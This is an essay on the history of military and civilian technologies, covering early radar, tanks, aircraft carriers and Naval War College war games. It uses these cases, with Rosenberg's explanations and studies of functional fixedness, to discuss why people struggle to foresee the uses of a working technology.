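Some engineers saw aircraft disturb radio reception but did not think of using the effect for defence. In 1933 three researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories published a study of how very short radio waves travel. They mentioned that a plane flying about 1,500 feet overhead had made their signal flutter about four times a second. According to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*, British Post Office engineers had noticed similar disturbances in 1931 and 1932 and described them in a report called "Interference by Aeroplanes". Both groups were trying to provide clear telephone and radio links, so to them an aircraft that spoiled reception was a fault. Of all the early observers, these engineers came closest to missing the use altogether, although nobody had asked them how to find aircraft.

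Those responsible for Britain's air defence badly needed a way to do that. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes their best existing method, concrete reflectors up to 60 metres across that focused the sound of engines onto microphones. These could detect an aircraft 30 to 40 km away, which gave about four minutes' warning if it was flying at 500 km/h. By the time the sound arrived, the aircraft had moved about 15 km.

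Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of research, first looked into the "death ray" that inventors regularly claimed to have. The Ministry had offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards. In early 1935 Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, head of the government's Radio Research Station, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its pilot. Watson-Watt disguised the problem as a question about heating water and passed it to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. Wilkins guessed its real purpose, according to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*.

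Accounts differ on the exact figures he was given. In the version that Radar Pages reports, the pilot is 75 kg of water with a cross-section of one square metre, and the ray has to warm him by 2°C in ten minutes from 600 metres away. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Heating 75 kg of water by 2°C takes about 630,000 joules. Over 600 seconds, that is roughly 1,050 watts, all of which has to arrive on one square metre.
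2. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere. At 600 metres, the sphere has an area of about 4.5 million square metres, so the transmitter needs nearly 5 billion watts.
3. An antenna that concentrates the power about 160 times reduces this to 30 million watts.

The BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, by comparison, radiated 10,000 watts. The assumptions also overstated the death ray's effect, since they had the pilot absorbing all the energy that reached him. In a real aircraft, the metal would have shielded him.

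Watson-Watt told the Ministry that the idea was impractical, but that his staff were looking at the "less unpromising" problem of detecting aircraft by radio. Wilkins calculated how strong an echo would be, using a method that Austin (1999) reconstructs in *Precursors to Radar*. Wilkins treated a bomber's wings, about 25 metres across, as a simple antenna. Such an antenna responds best to waves twice its own length, so he used a wavelength of 50 metres. He assumed the bomber was 6 km up and 6 km away horizontally, or about 8.5 km from the transmitter in a straight line.

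Each ampere of current in the transmitting antenna would produce waves with a strength of 14 millivolts per metre at the bomber. These would drive about 1.5 milliamps through its wings, which would send back an echo of about 15 microvolts per metre. Short-wave stations commonly used 15 amperes, so even after a large allowance for losses, the echo at the receiver would be about a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which existing equipment could easily pick up.

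The two calculations differed so much because a receiver can amplify a faint signal, whereas a death ray has to deliver all its energy to the target. On these figures, the waves reaching the bomber would carry about a tenth of a milliwatt per square metre, nearly nine million times less than the death ray needed.

On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins tested the idea in front of one official observer by having a bomber fly through the beam from Daventry. They used two antennas to cancel the signal directly from the transmitter, so that only reflections would move the trace on their screen. The trace moved when the bomber was as far as 13 km away, according to the Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*. The Air Ministry provided £10,000 for further work.

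This experiment measured neither range nor direction. In that respect it showed no more than Hyland had seen in 1930, and the American laboratory had since detected aircraft much farther away. Britain responded differently because the Air Ministry had already set up a committee, under the chemist Henry Tizard, to look for better defences against bombers. The equipment could also stay on the ground, so the US Navy's main objection did not apply.

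Watson-Watt had also explained how to turn a flicker into something useful. His memorandum that February proposed using pulses to measure range and suggested ways to find an aircraft's bearing and height. He soon proposed a chain of stations along the coast and a way to identify friendly aircraft.

### How Britain turned detections into interceptions

Even when a bomber's position is known, guiding a fighter to it is hard, because both aircraft are moving and the bomber may turn. In August 1936 the Royal Air Force began trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent, to find out how ground controllers could direct fighters. Campbell describes the trials in detail in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*. She is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who arranged them, and wants him to get more credit, but she draws on the official correspondence.

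At first the bombers flew straight along agreed courses, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers were free to turn, the controllers had to keep recalculating the fighters' courses, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937 the controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber in 17 of 20 trials, even when it changed height, speed and course. They did this without radar, so the Air Force was working out how to use information about bombers' positions before it had the equipment to supply it.

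A pilot could often see a bomber from three miles away by day, but not at night. Watson-Watt had warned in February 1936 that good daytime radar would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud, and his team started work on a radar set small enough for a fighter to carry. The set did not become effective until 1941, after months of German night raids.

The coastal stations, known as Chain Home, began continuous operation in spring 1939. Their crews telephoned reports to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff combined overlapping and sometimes contradictory readings into a single track for each raid. The radar faced out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps followed aircraft by eye and ear once they crossed the coast. Staff in operations rooms displayed the tracks on large map tables, and local controllers chose which squadrons to send and guided them by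 radio. Fighter Command could therefore keep most of its fighters on the ground until a raid was coming, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on constant patrols.

Germany's radar was in some ways better than Britain's. Chain Home depended on tall fixed masts that sent radio waves over a wide area, and its height readings were often poor. Germany's Freya warning set could not measure height, but it used a much shorter wavelength, about 2.4 metres, and its crew could turn the antenna and move the set to a new site. The German navy had a set that helped ships aim their guns, and the Würzburg, which came into service in 1940, could direct anti-aircraft fire.

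German radar could also lead to successful interceptions. On 18 December 1939 a Freya detected British bombers about 70 miles away as they approached the north German coast. Officers at first doubted the report, which delayed the fighters, but the fighters still helped destroy 12 of the 22 bombers. In 1940, however, Germany had no national network that routinely combined radar reports and used them to control fighters. It had planned mainly for attack, so it had less reason to build one.

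German intelligence officers knew that the British directed their fighters by radio, but they misjudged what this made possible. A report of 7 August 1940 concluded that ground control tied squadrons to their own stations, so the British were unlikely to gather strong forces quickly where they needed them. In practice, controllers could send squadrons from several airfields against the same raid. This is one of the clearest misjudgments about use in radar's early history, because the officers knew the method and mistook its main advantage for a weakness.

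### The contact at Pearl Harbor

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at seven, but they left the set on so that Elliott could practise. At 7:02 they saw an echo so large that Lockard thought the set might be broken. It came from a big group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north.

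The radar operators telephoned the Army's information centre, where most of the staff had just left for breakfast. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on only his second shift there, assumed the aircraft on the screen were American bombers he was expecting from California, and told the operators not to worry. The first Japanese bombs fell less than an hour after the first echo.

The set had performed extremely well, and Tyler's guess was plausible, because the American bombers did arrive that morning from a roughly similar direction. The Army had copied parts of the British system, including a plotting table and telephone lines to the radar stations. But it had no reliable way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and nobody on duty had the job of checking with the Navy and the bomber force. Lockard did not tell Tyler how many aircraft the echo suggested, and the number might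 have made Tyler doubt his explanation. A prompt alarm would have left perhaps half an hour to man guns and get some fighters into the air, but it probably could not have prevented the attack.

### What a test of the set would have shown

Engineers testing a radar set on its own would have measured how far away it could detect an aircraft, how accurately it gave range, bearing and height, and how often it broke down. These results matter, and they would have exposed the weaknesses of Hülsmeyer's device and Page's first pulse set. The Opana set would have passed easily. But the test would not have shown how long a report took to reach someone who could act on it, whether that person could tell whose the aircraft were, or whether fighters could reach them in time.

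The Biggin Hill trials measured much of what such a test would have left out, even before the radar was ready. The Air Force could design them because it already knew what it wanted radar for. The Post Office engineers could have measured the disturbance from passing aircraft very carefully, but they had no reason to test whether a fighter could meet a bomber until somebody thought of using the disturbance to find bombers.

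## How did armies and navies learn what tanks and aircraft carriers were for?

Armies and navies had tanks and aircraft carriers before they had worked out how best to use them, almost the opposite of the Royal Air Force's experience with radar, where it knew what it wanted before it had a working set. Tanks had an obvious first use in crossing trenches, and carriers in taking aircraft to sea to look for the enemy. Officers then spent about twenty years working out what else to do with them. Much of this was doctrine, such as how many to use at once and what to send with them.

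### A machine for crossing trenches

At least two inventors offered armies an armoured vehicle on tracks before the First World War. Gunther Burstyn, an Austro-Hungarian officer, proposed one in 1911, and Lancelot de Mole, an Australian engineer, sent a design to the British War Office in 1912. Both armies rejected the proposals. Neither army then faced a continuous line of trenches, so neither had an obvious need for a vehicle that could cross one. By the end of 1914 such a line ran from the Swiss border to the Belgian coast, and barbed wire and machine guns stopped most infantry attacks on it.

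In early 1916 the British tested a prototype tank, nicknamed Mother, on a course of trenches, craters and wire at Hatfield Park. It got across, and the Army ordered 100 tanks. The trial was a sound test of the job the designers had in mind, but the Army could not learn from it how many tanks should attack together, what the artillery should do beforehand, or what the infantry should do once the tanks were through.

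Those questions came up as soon as tanks went into action, on the Somme on 15 September 1916. The British had 49 available, and about 32 reached their starting points. Commanders spread them among the infantry in small groups. The artillery left gaps in its barrage for the tanks to drive through, so where a tank broke down, the infantry faced machine-gunners the artillery had not shelled. Tanks helped to take the village of Flers, but the British did not break through.

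At Cambrai on 20 November 1917, the British used more than 400 tanks on one stretch of firm ground. Gunners normally fired ranging shots before an attack, which warned the defenders. This time they calculated their aim from maps and surveys and held their fire until the tanks moved off. The attackers advanced about four miles in places on the first day, a long way for that war.

The tank itself had changed little between the Somme and Cambrai. The Mark IV had better armour than the Mark I but much the same engine, and it still moved at about walking pace. The British did better at Cambrai because they used more tanks, chose better ground and kept the artillery quiet until the attack began. But by the first evening about 180 tanks were out of action, and ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and took back much of what they had lost.

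### Two decades of argument over tanks

Britain formed an experimental force of tanks, motorised infantry and artillery in 1927 and soon broke it up. In 1931 a British brigade showed that its commander could direct many moving tanks by radio. But the Army never settled on one role for tanks, and it ended up with slow, heavily armoured ones to accompany the infantry and fast, thinly armoured ones to do the work of cavalry.

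France built many good tanks and spread most of them among the infantry, following a doctrine of carefully timed advances under central control. Its cavalry formed mechanised divisions during the 1930s, but France created its first heavy armoured divisions only after the Second World War had begun. In the United States, Congress assigned tanks to the infantry in 1920, and the Army did not form a separate armoured force until July 1940.

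The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, so its officers practised with mock-ups and at a secret school in the Soviet Union. Germany formed its first three panzer divisions in 1935 and had ten by May 1940. These divisions combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers, many of them in vehicles so that they could keep up. Since 1916, tanks had been able to break into a defended position, but they needed infantry to hold it and guns to deal with whatever stopped them. When the rest of the force walked, the tanks had to wait or go on alone. Radios also let commanders redirect a force on the move instead of fixing its route and timetable beforehand.

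The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) uses Germany's 1940 invasion of France as its example of surprise achieved by applying available equipment in a new way. The heavy tanks for which Germany later became famous did not yet exist. Many French tanks had thicker armour than the German tanks they met, and some had better guns. But the Germans did benefit from radios, which their tanks usually had and many French tanks lacked, and from newer tanks in which the commander could concentrate on commanding. In most French tanks, the commander also had to load and fire the turret gun.

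Historians disagree about how new the German methods were. Williamson Murray traces them to the combined-arms tactics the German army had developed by 1918, to which it later added tanks. Karl-Heinz Frieser, in his history of the 1940 campaign, argues that Germany had no ready-made doctrine of lightning war, and that a few panzer commanders won quickly by going further than their superiors intended. Most of the German army still moved on foot and depended on horses.

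Historians disagree about why France lost in 1940. Robert Doughty emphasises French doctrine, which left commanders too slow to respond when the battle didn't go to plan. Ernest May puts more weight on intelligence and planning. The French sent their best mobile forces into the Low Countries, while the main German attack came through the Ardennes. If May is right, France might have held out with the same doctrine had it placed its reserves better. The German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan also did not depend on tanks alone, because infantry and engineers crossed first, in boats, under cover of heavy air attacks.

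Frieser's account makes the German success look less like foresight. Some officers had a clear idea of what massed tanks could do, but their high command doubted it until the campaign was well under way.

### Scouting for the battleships

In November 1910 Eugene Ely, a civilian pilot, took off from a wooden platform on the American cruiser *Birmingham*. The following January he landed on another cruiser, *Pennsylvania*, where hooks on his aircraft caught ropes weighted with sandbags. To most naval officers, the obvious use for shipboard aircraft was to help the battleships. Pilots could look for the enemy fleet and, once the guns opened fire, report where the shells were falling. Beyond about 20,000 yards, gunners needed those reports to correct their aim.

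This view was reasonable at the time, because the naval aircraft of the mid-1920s could not carry enough explosive to sink a carrier (Horwood and Price, 2021, *A Fundamental Weapon*). Some officers expected much more of them. Rear Admiral William Sims, president of the US Naval War College, told Congress in February 1921 that the carrier might become "a capital ship more powerful than the battleship". When a congressman asked whether many officers agreed, Sims replied that he would know after a war game at the College, in which half the students would have a fleet with plenty of carriers and the other half a fleet of battleships.

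The older view lasted through the decade. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1928), carriers involved "no new basic principles" and their functions exactly paralleled those of other warships.

### How officers played the games

For most of the 1920s the US Navy had only one carrier, *Langley*, a converted coal ship that it used for experiments. Two very large ones, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, did not enter service until late 1927. American officers therefore had to work out how carriers might fight before the Navy had a fleet of them. In *Winning a future war*, an official US Navy history, Friedman (2017) uses the Naval War College's records to reconstruct how they did this.

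Students played long campaigns on charts and battles on a large game board. In a battle, each move usually stood for three minutes:

1. The players wrote orders and plotted what their ships and aircraft would do. Screens or separate rooms stopped them from seeing more than they could have seen at sea.
2. They communicated in writing, and the staff held messages back to allow for coding and transmission.
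3. Umpires worked out the hits and damage from tables, and the players then moved their ships.
4. The staff kept a record of every move, from which they wrote a history of the battle.

The College's rules made a large carrier hard to sink but very easy to disable. It could survive 12 hits from a 14-inch naval gun, the College's unit of damage. But under the 1923 rules, two 100-pound bombs would wreck its flight deck, as would ten 25-pound bombs, which even a fighter could carry. Only a shipyard could repair the deck.

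In air combat, the umpires treated each side's strength as proportional to the square of its numbers. Suppose 50 fighters met 40 torpedo bombers, which the rules treated as equal, aircraft for aircraft. Their strengths would be in the ratio of 50² to 40², or about 25 to 16. In the first nine minutes, the two sides would together lose 10% of their 90 aircraft, or nine. The umpires divided losses in inverse proportion to strength, so the smaller side would lose 5.5 and the larger side 3.5, before rounding. The smaller side would start the next round at a greater disadvantage.

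Under this rule, forty aircraft arriving together had four times the strength of twenty, so sending the forty in two waves of twenty halved their total strength.

Other rules covered take-offs, landings and accidents. Under the 1923 rules, a fighter could take off every 15 seconds and a torpedo bomber every minute, but only one aircraft could land every two minutes, and one landing in 20 wrecked the aircraft. These figures were partly guesswork, and the College revised them every year using reports from the fleet.

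### What the players discovered

In early 1924 the students played a battle over a convoy. The American side, Blue, had to bring supplies from Guam to the Philippines, and the Japanese side, Orange, had to stop the convoy. Each side had one carrier, plus fighters on other ships. The staff had not designed the game to test carriers, and Orange's main plan was a torpedo attack at night.

Both commanders worked out that they needed control of the air before they could do much else. The best way to get it was to wreck the other side's flight deck, so the two carriers became the main targets. Orange sent out unarmed scouts to lure Blue's fighters away, but most of the Blue pilots recognised them as decoys. In Orange's first attack, Blue shot down 8 of 12 bombers, and the rest missed. On the second day Blue found the Orange carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit and destroyed the flight deck,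 leaving the Orange aircraft still in the air with nowhere to land.

At one point Blue had 41 fighters overhead defending it, many of them short of fuel. At one landing every two minutes, it would have taken 82 minutes to land them all, and seventeen had to ditch in the sea. The players had found that the speed at which a carrier could land its aircraft was a more important limit than the size of the ship or the number of aircraft the Navy could buy.

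A second game, in January 1925, set two large American carriers against six smaller British ones, with about the same number of aircraft on each side. The instructions gave aircraft the usual role of scouting and spotting for the guns. Even so, the players fought a huge air battle, and both American flight decks were soon unusable.

The umpires stopped play after 87 moves, which represented more than four hours of battle. The British side controlled the air, so its spotters could direct accurate fire at 24,000 to 26,000 yards, a range at which the American battleships could not reply effectively. Accounts of British losses differ. Horwood and Price write that all six British carriers were still operating, while Friedman reports that four had lost their flight decks. In both accounts, the British, who had more flight decks than the Americans, still had at least two when the Americans had none.

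The College concluded from games like these that a carrier should do as much damage as possible with its first strike, because it might not get to launch another. A battleship could wear down an opponent over hours of firing, but a carrier had to send off one large group of aircraft, and the side that did so first could leave the other with no working flight deck. Under the 1925 rules, a carrier could launch at most nine fighters or seven torpedo bombers in one burst. The Navy therefore began to think about filling the deck with aircraft, starting them together and launching them as fast as possible.

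### Reeves and the *Langley*

Captain Joseph Reeves was a student at the College during the 1924 game and almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft. He ran the College's tactics department during the 1925 game. That September he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, which then mostly meant the eight on *Langley*. Reeves sent his pilots a long list known as the "Thousand and One Questions", and in November he told them that he meant to raise the number of aircraft on the ship to 14 and then go higher.

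Landing was the main obstacle, because the crew had to lower each aircraft into the hangar before the next could land. Reeves had them push it to the front of the flight deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked aircraft from the next one to land. In December 1925 the crew needed 35 minutes to land and stow ten aircraft, or three and a half minutes each. By August 1926 they had cut this to 90 seconds each. Reeves expected to carry 28 aircraft on the same ship, three and a half times as many as before.

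The time between landings limits how many aircraft a carrier can recover before the rest run out of fuel. If returning aircraft have enough fuel to wait *F* minutes, and one can land every *t* minutes, the carrier can recover about *F*/*t* of them. If the aircraft had half an hour's fuel left, it could recover 8 at the old rate, 20 at one every 90 seconds, and 60 at one every 30 seconds.

Many pilots disliked the new method, since a mistake now meant hitting the barrier or the aircraft behind it. Friedman thinks they were right about the danger, and that Reeves accepted it because the games had shown him how much the number of aircraft mattered. The evidence for Reeves's motive is circumstantial. He left no record of his reaction to the games, and his thesis at the College had been about battleship gunnery. But aircraft in the games had run out of fuel while waiting to land, and Reeves went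 straight from the games to a ship where he worked on that problem.

The College then put his results into its rules, so later students played with carriers that worked more like his:

| Rule | 1923 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between fighter take-offs | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time between torpedo bomber take-offs | 1 minute | 15 seconds |
| Time between daytime landings | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
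| Time to land 60 aircraft, at these rates | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

Parking aircraft on deck also let American carriers hold more than would fit in their hangars. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

The games also influenced ship design. In 1926 Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, then at the College, studied how crews moved aircraft around a carrier by pushing cardboard ones across model decks. He recommended a flight deck that a crew could repair quickly after light bombs hit it. Later American carriers had light wooden decks on steel frames, and engineers found these decks surprisingly easy to patch. The 1928 rules allowed a crew 20 days to make temporary repairs after a hit from a 1,000-pound bomb. By 1939 the figure for a single such hit was six hours.

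### The attack on the Panama Canal

The Navy also held large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* first took part in January 1929, in Fleet Problem IX. A Blue fleet with *Lexington* had to defend the Panama Canal, and a Black fleet with *Saratoga* had to put it out of action.

Admiral William Pratt, who commanded Black, planned to take battleships, destroyers and *Saratoga* together on a long detour towards the Galápagos Islands. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the budget did not cover the fuel to send all the destroyers that way. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, suggested sending *Saratoga* with just one cruiser, and Pratt agreed. The Navy therefore first tried an independent carrier force partly because it was short of money.

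*Saratoga* began launching aircraft before dawn on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal. The Naval History and Heritage Command puts the number at 70, although Time magazine reported 45. The aircraft surprised the defenders and reached the locks at about seven o'clock. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the canal unusable. The attackers lost no aircraft to enemy action, though several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender.

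The carriers themselves did badly. Black battleships came out of a squall and caught *Lexington* at close range. She should have counted as sunk, but the umpires only slowed her down so that she could stay in the exercise. The next day, Blue battleships found *Saratoga* in fog after she had launched her aircraft, and the umpires ruled her sunk. A submarine then "sank" her again.

Two admirals drew different conclusions from the exercise. Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, worried that officers had put the carriers in great danger. Pratt thought the canal was worth losing *Saratoga* for. They disagreed about how valuable a carrier was, which the exercise could not settle.

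The strike did make an independent carrier force easier to imagine. A 1930 U.S. Naval Institute article cited *Saratoga*'s "spectacular simulated attack" and predicted that ships of her type would form the nucleus of a fast naval air striking force. Only two years earlier, the Institute had published the article that said carriers needed no new principles. The 1930 article recommended cruiser support for carriers that lacked gun power, but only light forces for ships like *Saratoga* and *Lexington*, which had heavy guns of their own.

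### What the games got wrong

Some of the numbers in the rules were wrong. Under the 1928 rules, three quarters of air-dropped torpedoes ran properly, and half of those hit a large ship in good conditions, so nearly four in ten hit overall. This was far too generous, and at Midway the American torpedo bombers suffered very heavy losses. The 1938 rules made fighters much too weak: 40 fighters attacking 20 bombers would lose 12 aircraft and shoot down only four.

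A wrong number in the rules could also lead to a bad recommendation. In the mid-1920s the College favoured several small carriers over a few large ones, partly because carriers of any size launched aircraft at about the same slow rate. This advice helped persuade the Navy to choose a small design for its next carrier, *Ranger*. Reeves's methods then made launching much faster, which removed much of the small ships' advantage. By 1931, before *Ranger* was finished, hardly anyone wanted another carrier like her. The College's players had compared the ships correctly under the rules, but the rules were based on crews who had not yet learned to work quickly.

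Other mistakes came from what the games left out. Umpires added up damage hit by hit, so they never allowed for one bomb setting off fuel and ammunition. Under the rules, a few bombs would have disabled the four Japanese carriers at Midway but not sunk them. The games also dealt poorly with night fighting. The Navy rarely practised it for fear of accidents, and suffered for this in the Solomon Islands in 1942. The games did not show how controllers could use radar to direct fighters, because the Navy wrote most of the rules before it had radar. No surviving game includes the attack on Pearl Harbor.

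The College's largest mistake was never predicting that carriers would replace battleships as the most important ships in the fleet. Students learned that they needed control of the air, but most of them wanted it so that their battleships could win. The Navy also did not always follow the lesson that the students learned. In 1934 the Navy moved the College out of the office that planned its wars and into the naval education system, where it lost much of its influence. The shipbuilding programmes for 1939 and 1940 contained no new carriers, even though years of games had suggested that the Navy could never have enough of them.

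Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied at Newport and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, said in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the Japanese suicide attacks. The war games were less like forecasts than this suggests, because students played so many over two decades that almost everything happened in one of them. An officer who had seen an event in a game might recognise it sooner when it happened, even if he had not expected it.

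### Britain and Japan

Britain had a long lead in carriers after the First World War, and Sims told Congress that British naval aircraft were "almost ludicrously superior" to American ones. But in 1918 the new Royal Air Force had taken over the Royal Navy's aircraft and pilots. The two services competed for money, and the market for carrier aircraft stayed small. British officers also still measured a carrier's capacity by the number of aircraft that fitted in its hangar. They wanted carriers mainly to support the battleships, and a small number of aircraft seemed enough for that.

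British naval officers also played war games, and their tactical school gave them points for aggression even when their decisions turned out badly. This scoring may have helped the Royal Navy correct what it saw as excessive caution in the First World War, but it was less useful for finding out whether a new way of using aircraft would work.

Japan's experience suggests that the American games were not necessary for learning to use carriers. The Japanese navy built a powerful carrier striking force and used it at Pearl Harbor before any American admiral had commanded such an attack in war. But the games did help the Americans prepare for losses. Students played whole campaigns as well as single battles, so they saw how quickly both sides ran out of aircraft, and the US Navy prepared to train large numbers of pilots. Japan planned for a short war and made no such preparations, so it could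 not replace its experienced pilots when they died.

### Arguing and playing

Officers argued about tanks and carriers for two decades, but American naval officers could also test their arguments regularly in war games at the Naval War College. A student who believed in carriers had to command them against an opponent who was trying to win, and then explain the result. Playing this way led the 1924 students to make the enemy's flight deck their first target, although the staff had set them a problem about a convoy. Reeves could then work on landing times aboard a real ship, and the College could correct its game rules.

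The British Army ran serious experiments with tanks in its exercises of 1927 and 1931, and German officers held exercises and war games too. But the British Army broke up its experimental force before it had agreed what kind of war it was preparing for. It had an empire to police and was unsure whether it would fight in Europe again. The US Navy, by contrast, had a likely enemy in Japan and a definite problem, how to get a fleet across the Pacific. Students at the Naval War College in Newport could play out that crossing in war games year after year and compare the results.

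Scholars give other reasons for the Navy's success. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* says earlier accounts of the wartime carrier fleet emphasised shipbuilding and better aircraft, while recent ones treat it more as a system. Stephen Rosen, a political scientist, argues that new ways of fighting take hold in peacetime when senior officers make sure that younger specialists can win promotion. Congress helped in the 1920s by requiring that an aviator command each carrier. Thomas Hone, Friedman and Mark Mandeles, who compared British and American carriers, credit the exchange of ideas between the College, the fleet and the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics.

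These explanations are fairly compatible. Officers could learn from the games that a carrier needed to land its aircraft faster, but someone with authority over a ship had to make frightened pilots try it.

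## Why are the uses of a working technology hard to foresee?

The US Navy had a working aircraft carrier from 1922, but its officers still spent years finding out what carriers were good for. Companies and inventors have often had the same trouble with civilian technology. Rosenberg, the economist who described the 1940 gas turbine committee, collected many of these civilian mistakes. He complained that writers on innovation concentrate on whether an invention will work. He was more interested in what people get wrong once they know it works, and he gave five main, overlapping explanations for these errors.

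### Rosenberg's five explanations

New technologies usually start out primitive. ENIAC, an American computer of the mid-1940s, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. It was bound to be unreliable because it needed so many tubes to work at once. Before 1950 the common view was that a few computers would probably meet the world's demand, and Thomas Watson senior, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been roughly right about the computers that existed then. His mistake was failing to foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable they would become.

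The use of an invention may also depend on a second invention that nobody has perfected yet. Patent staff at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent the laser. According to the physicist Charles Townes, their reason was that light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". That was true of the past, and the optical fibres of the early 1960s, which doctors used to look inside the digestive tract, were not yet good enough for telephone calls. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000. To see how useful the laser would be to a telephone company, the patent staff would have had to foresee that optical fibres would improve.

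Sometimes a technology needs a new way of organising work before it becomes very useful. Factory owners who replaced steam with electricity often had to redesign the whole building and rearrange the machines before they gained much. About 40 years passed between the first dynamos of the early 1880s and a significant measured rise in productivity from electrified factories.

People also tend to think of a new technology as an addition to the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was unsuitable for a canal. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". A new system is much harder to imagine than an improvement to an old one, because so many parts of the new system do not exist yet.

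Inventors often set out to solve one narrow problem and produce something that turns out to be useful in other industries. British engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and they had no particular reason to think about transport. For a long time people regarded the engine purely as a pump. Later engineers improved it until it could drive textile mills, ironworks, ships and locomotives, and eventually generate electricity. By the middle of the nineteenth century, its main use in the United States was in transport.

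Rosenberg's last explanation is that someone has to identify a human need, which takes imagination as well as technical skill. Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages over long distances. Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which was a drawback for those customers but essential for broadcasting. When someone first proposed public broadcasts, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use, Sunday sermons. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, was unusual in imagining a radio in every household, playing music and news.

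Repeating a test would have helped with some of these problems more than others. In 1960 nobody could have sent telephone calls across the Atlantic by laser, so a test that found the laser useless for this would have been correct at the time. Anyone who repeated the test every few years would eventually have got a different answer. Broadcasting, by contrast, needed comparatively little further invention by 1915, when engineers could already send speech by radio over long distances. Yet that year the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company described the wireless telephone as mainly a way to reach places where wires could not go. Repeated tests of how clearly it carried a conversation would not have shown him that it could be used for broadcasting.

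Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty" for the position of people who considered the early laser. Someone who is uncertain about a horse race can at least list the horses and put rough odds on each. The people considering the laser had no list of possible uses to put odds on, so they could not sensibly calculate whether it was worth spending money to find out more.

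In a published reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr doubted that people had lacked imagination. He pointed out that writers had imagined a great deal, but most of it was wrong. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s who thought about the future expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, and few expected cheap personal computers and decentralised communication. If Mokyr is right, a longer list of possible uses may mainly add ones that never happen.

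### How the military cases fit

All four military technologies fit at least one of these explanations, but they do not fit them equally well.

| Explanation | Civilian example | Closest military parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive first version | Computer | Hülsmeyer's ship detector; Buckingham's heavy jet with a piston compressor |
| Missing complement | Laser and optical fibre | Tanks without radios or motorised infantry; jets without swept wings |
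| Thinking in terms of the old system | Railways as canal feeders | Carriers as scouts for battleships; tanks spread among the infantry |
| Solution that travels to another field | Steam engine | Radio pulses, first used to measure the ionosphere, then to find aircraft |
| Need that nobody had identified | Broadcasting | No good parallel |

The last row is nearly empty because armed forces usually knew what they needed, such as early warning of bombers. The British Post Office engineers who treated passing aircraft as interference are the closest match to Marconi, but the need they overlooked was well known elsewhere in the government. Military history is therefore a poor place to look for a surprise like broadcasting, where the purpose was new.

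Doctrine belongs in the table's row on missing complements, because panzer divisions and Reeves's deck crews had to reorganise their work around a machine, much as factory owners did with electricity.

Rosenberg called his own evidence "anecdotal" and deliberately chose important inventions, so it cannot show how common such surprises are.

### Fixed ideas and missing branches

People can overlook a use even when everything they need is in front of them. The German psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated this in the 1930s by asking people to fix small candles to a door at eye height. He gave them candles, matches, tacks and small cardboard boxes, along with other objects that were no help. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them.

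Duncker gave some participants empty boxes and others boxes filled with the candles, matches and tacks. Everyone who got empty boxes solved the problem, but fewer than half of those who got full ones did. Once people have seen an object do one job, they find it harder to see that it could do another, an effect Duncker called functional fixedness. His groups were very small, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with larger ones and got a similar result.

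The Naval Research Laboratory's engineers, who were slow to try their ionosphere pulses on aircraft, behaved rather like Duncker's participants who were given full boxes. The comparison is loose, because the engineers had far more than a few minutes but, unlike the participants, had no clearly stated problem and did not know that a solution existed. They did eventually find the answer.

Functional fixedness helps to explain why someone misses a particular use. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied a different weakness by testing how well people notice that something is missing from a list. They described the experiment again in a chapter titled *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

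The researchers used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. Theirs covered why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. They showed it to 93 students, and showed two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers asked everyone to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many fell into each category.

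Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14% there. They spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%.

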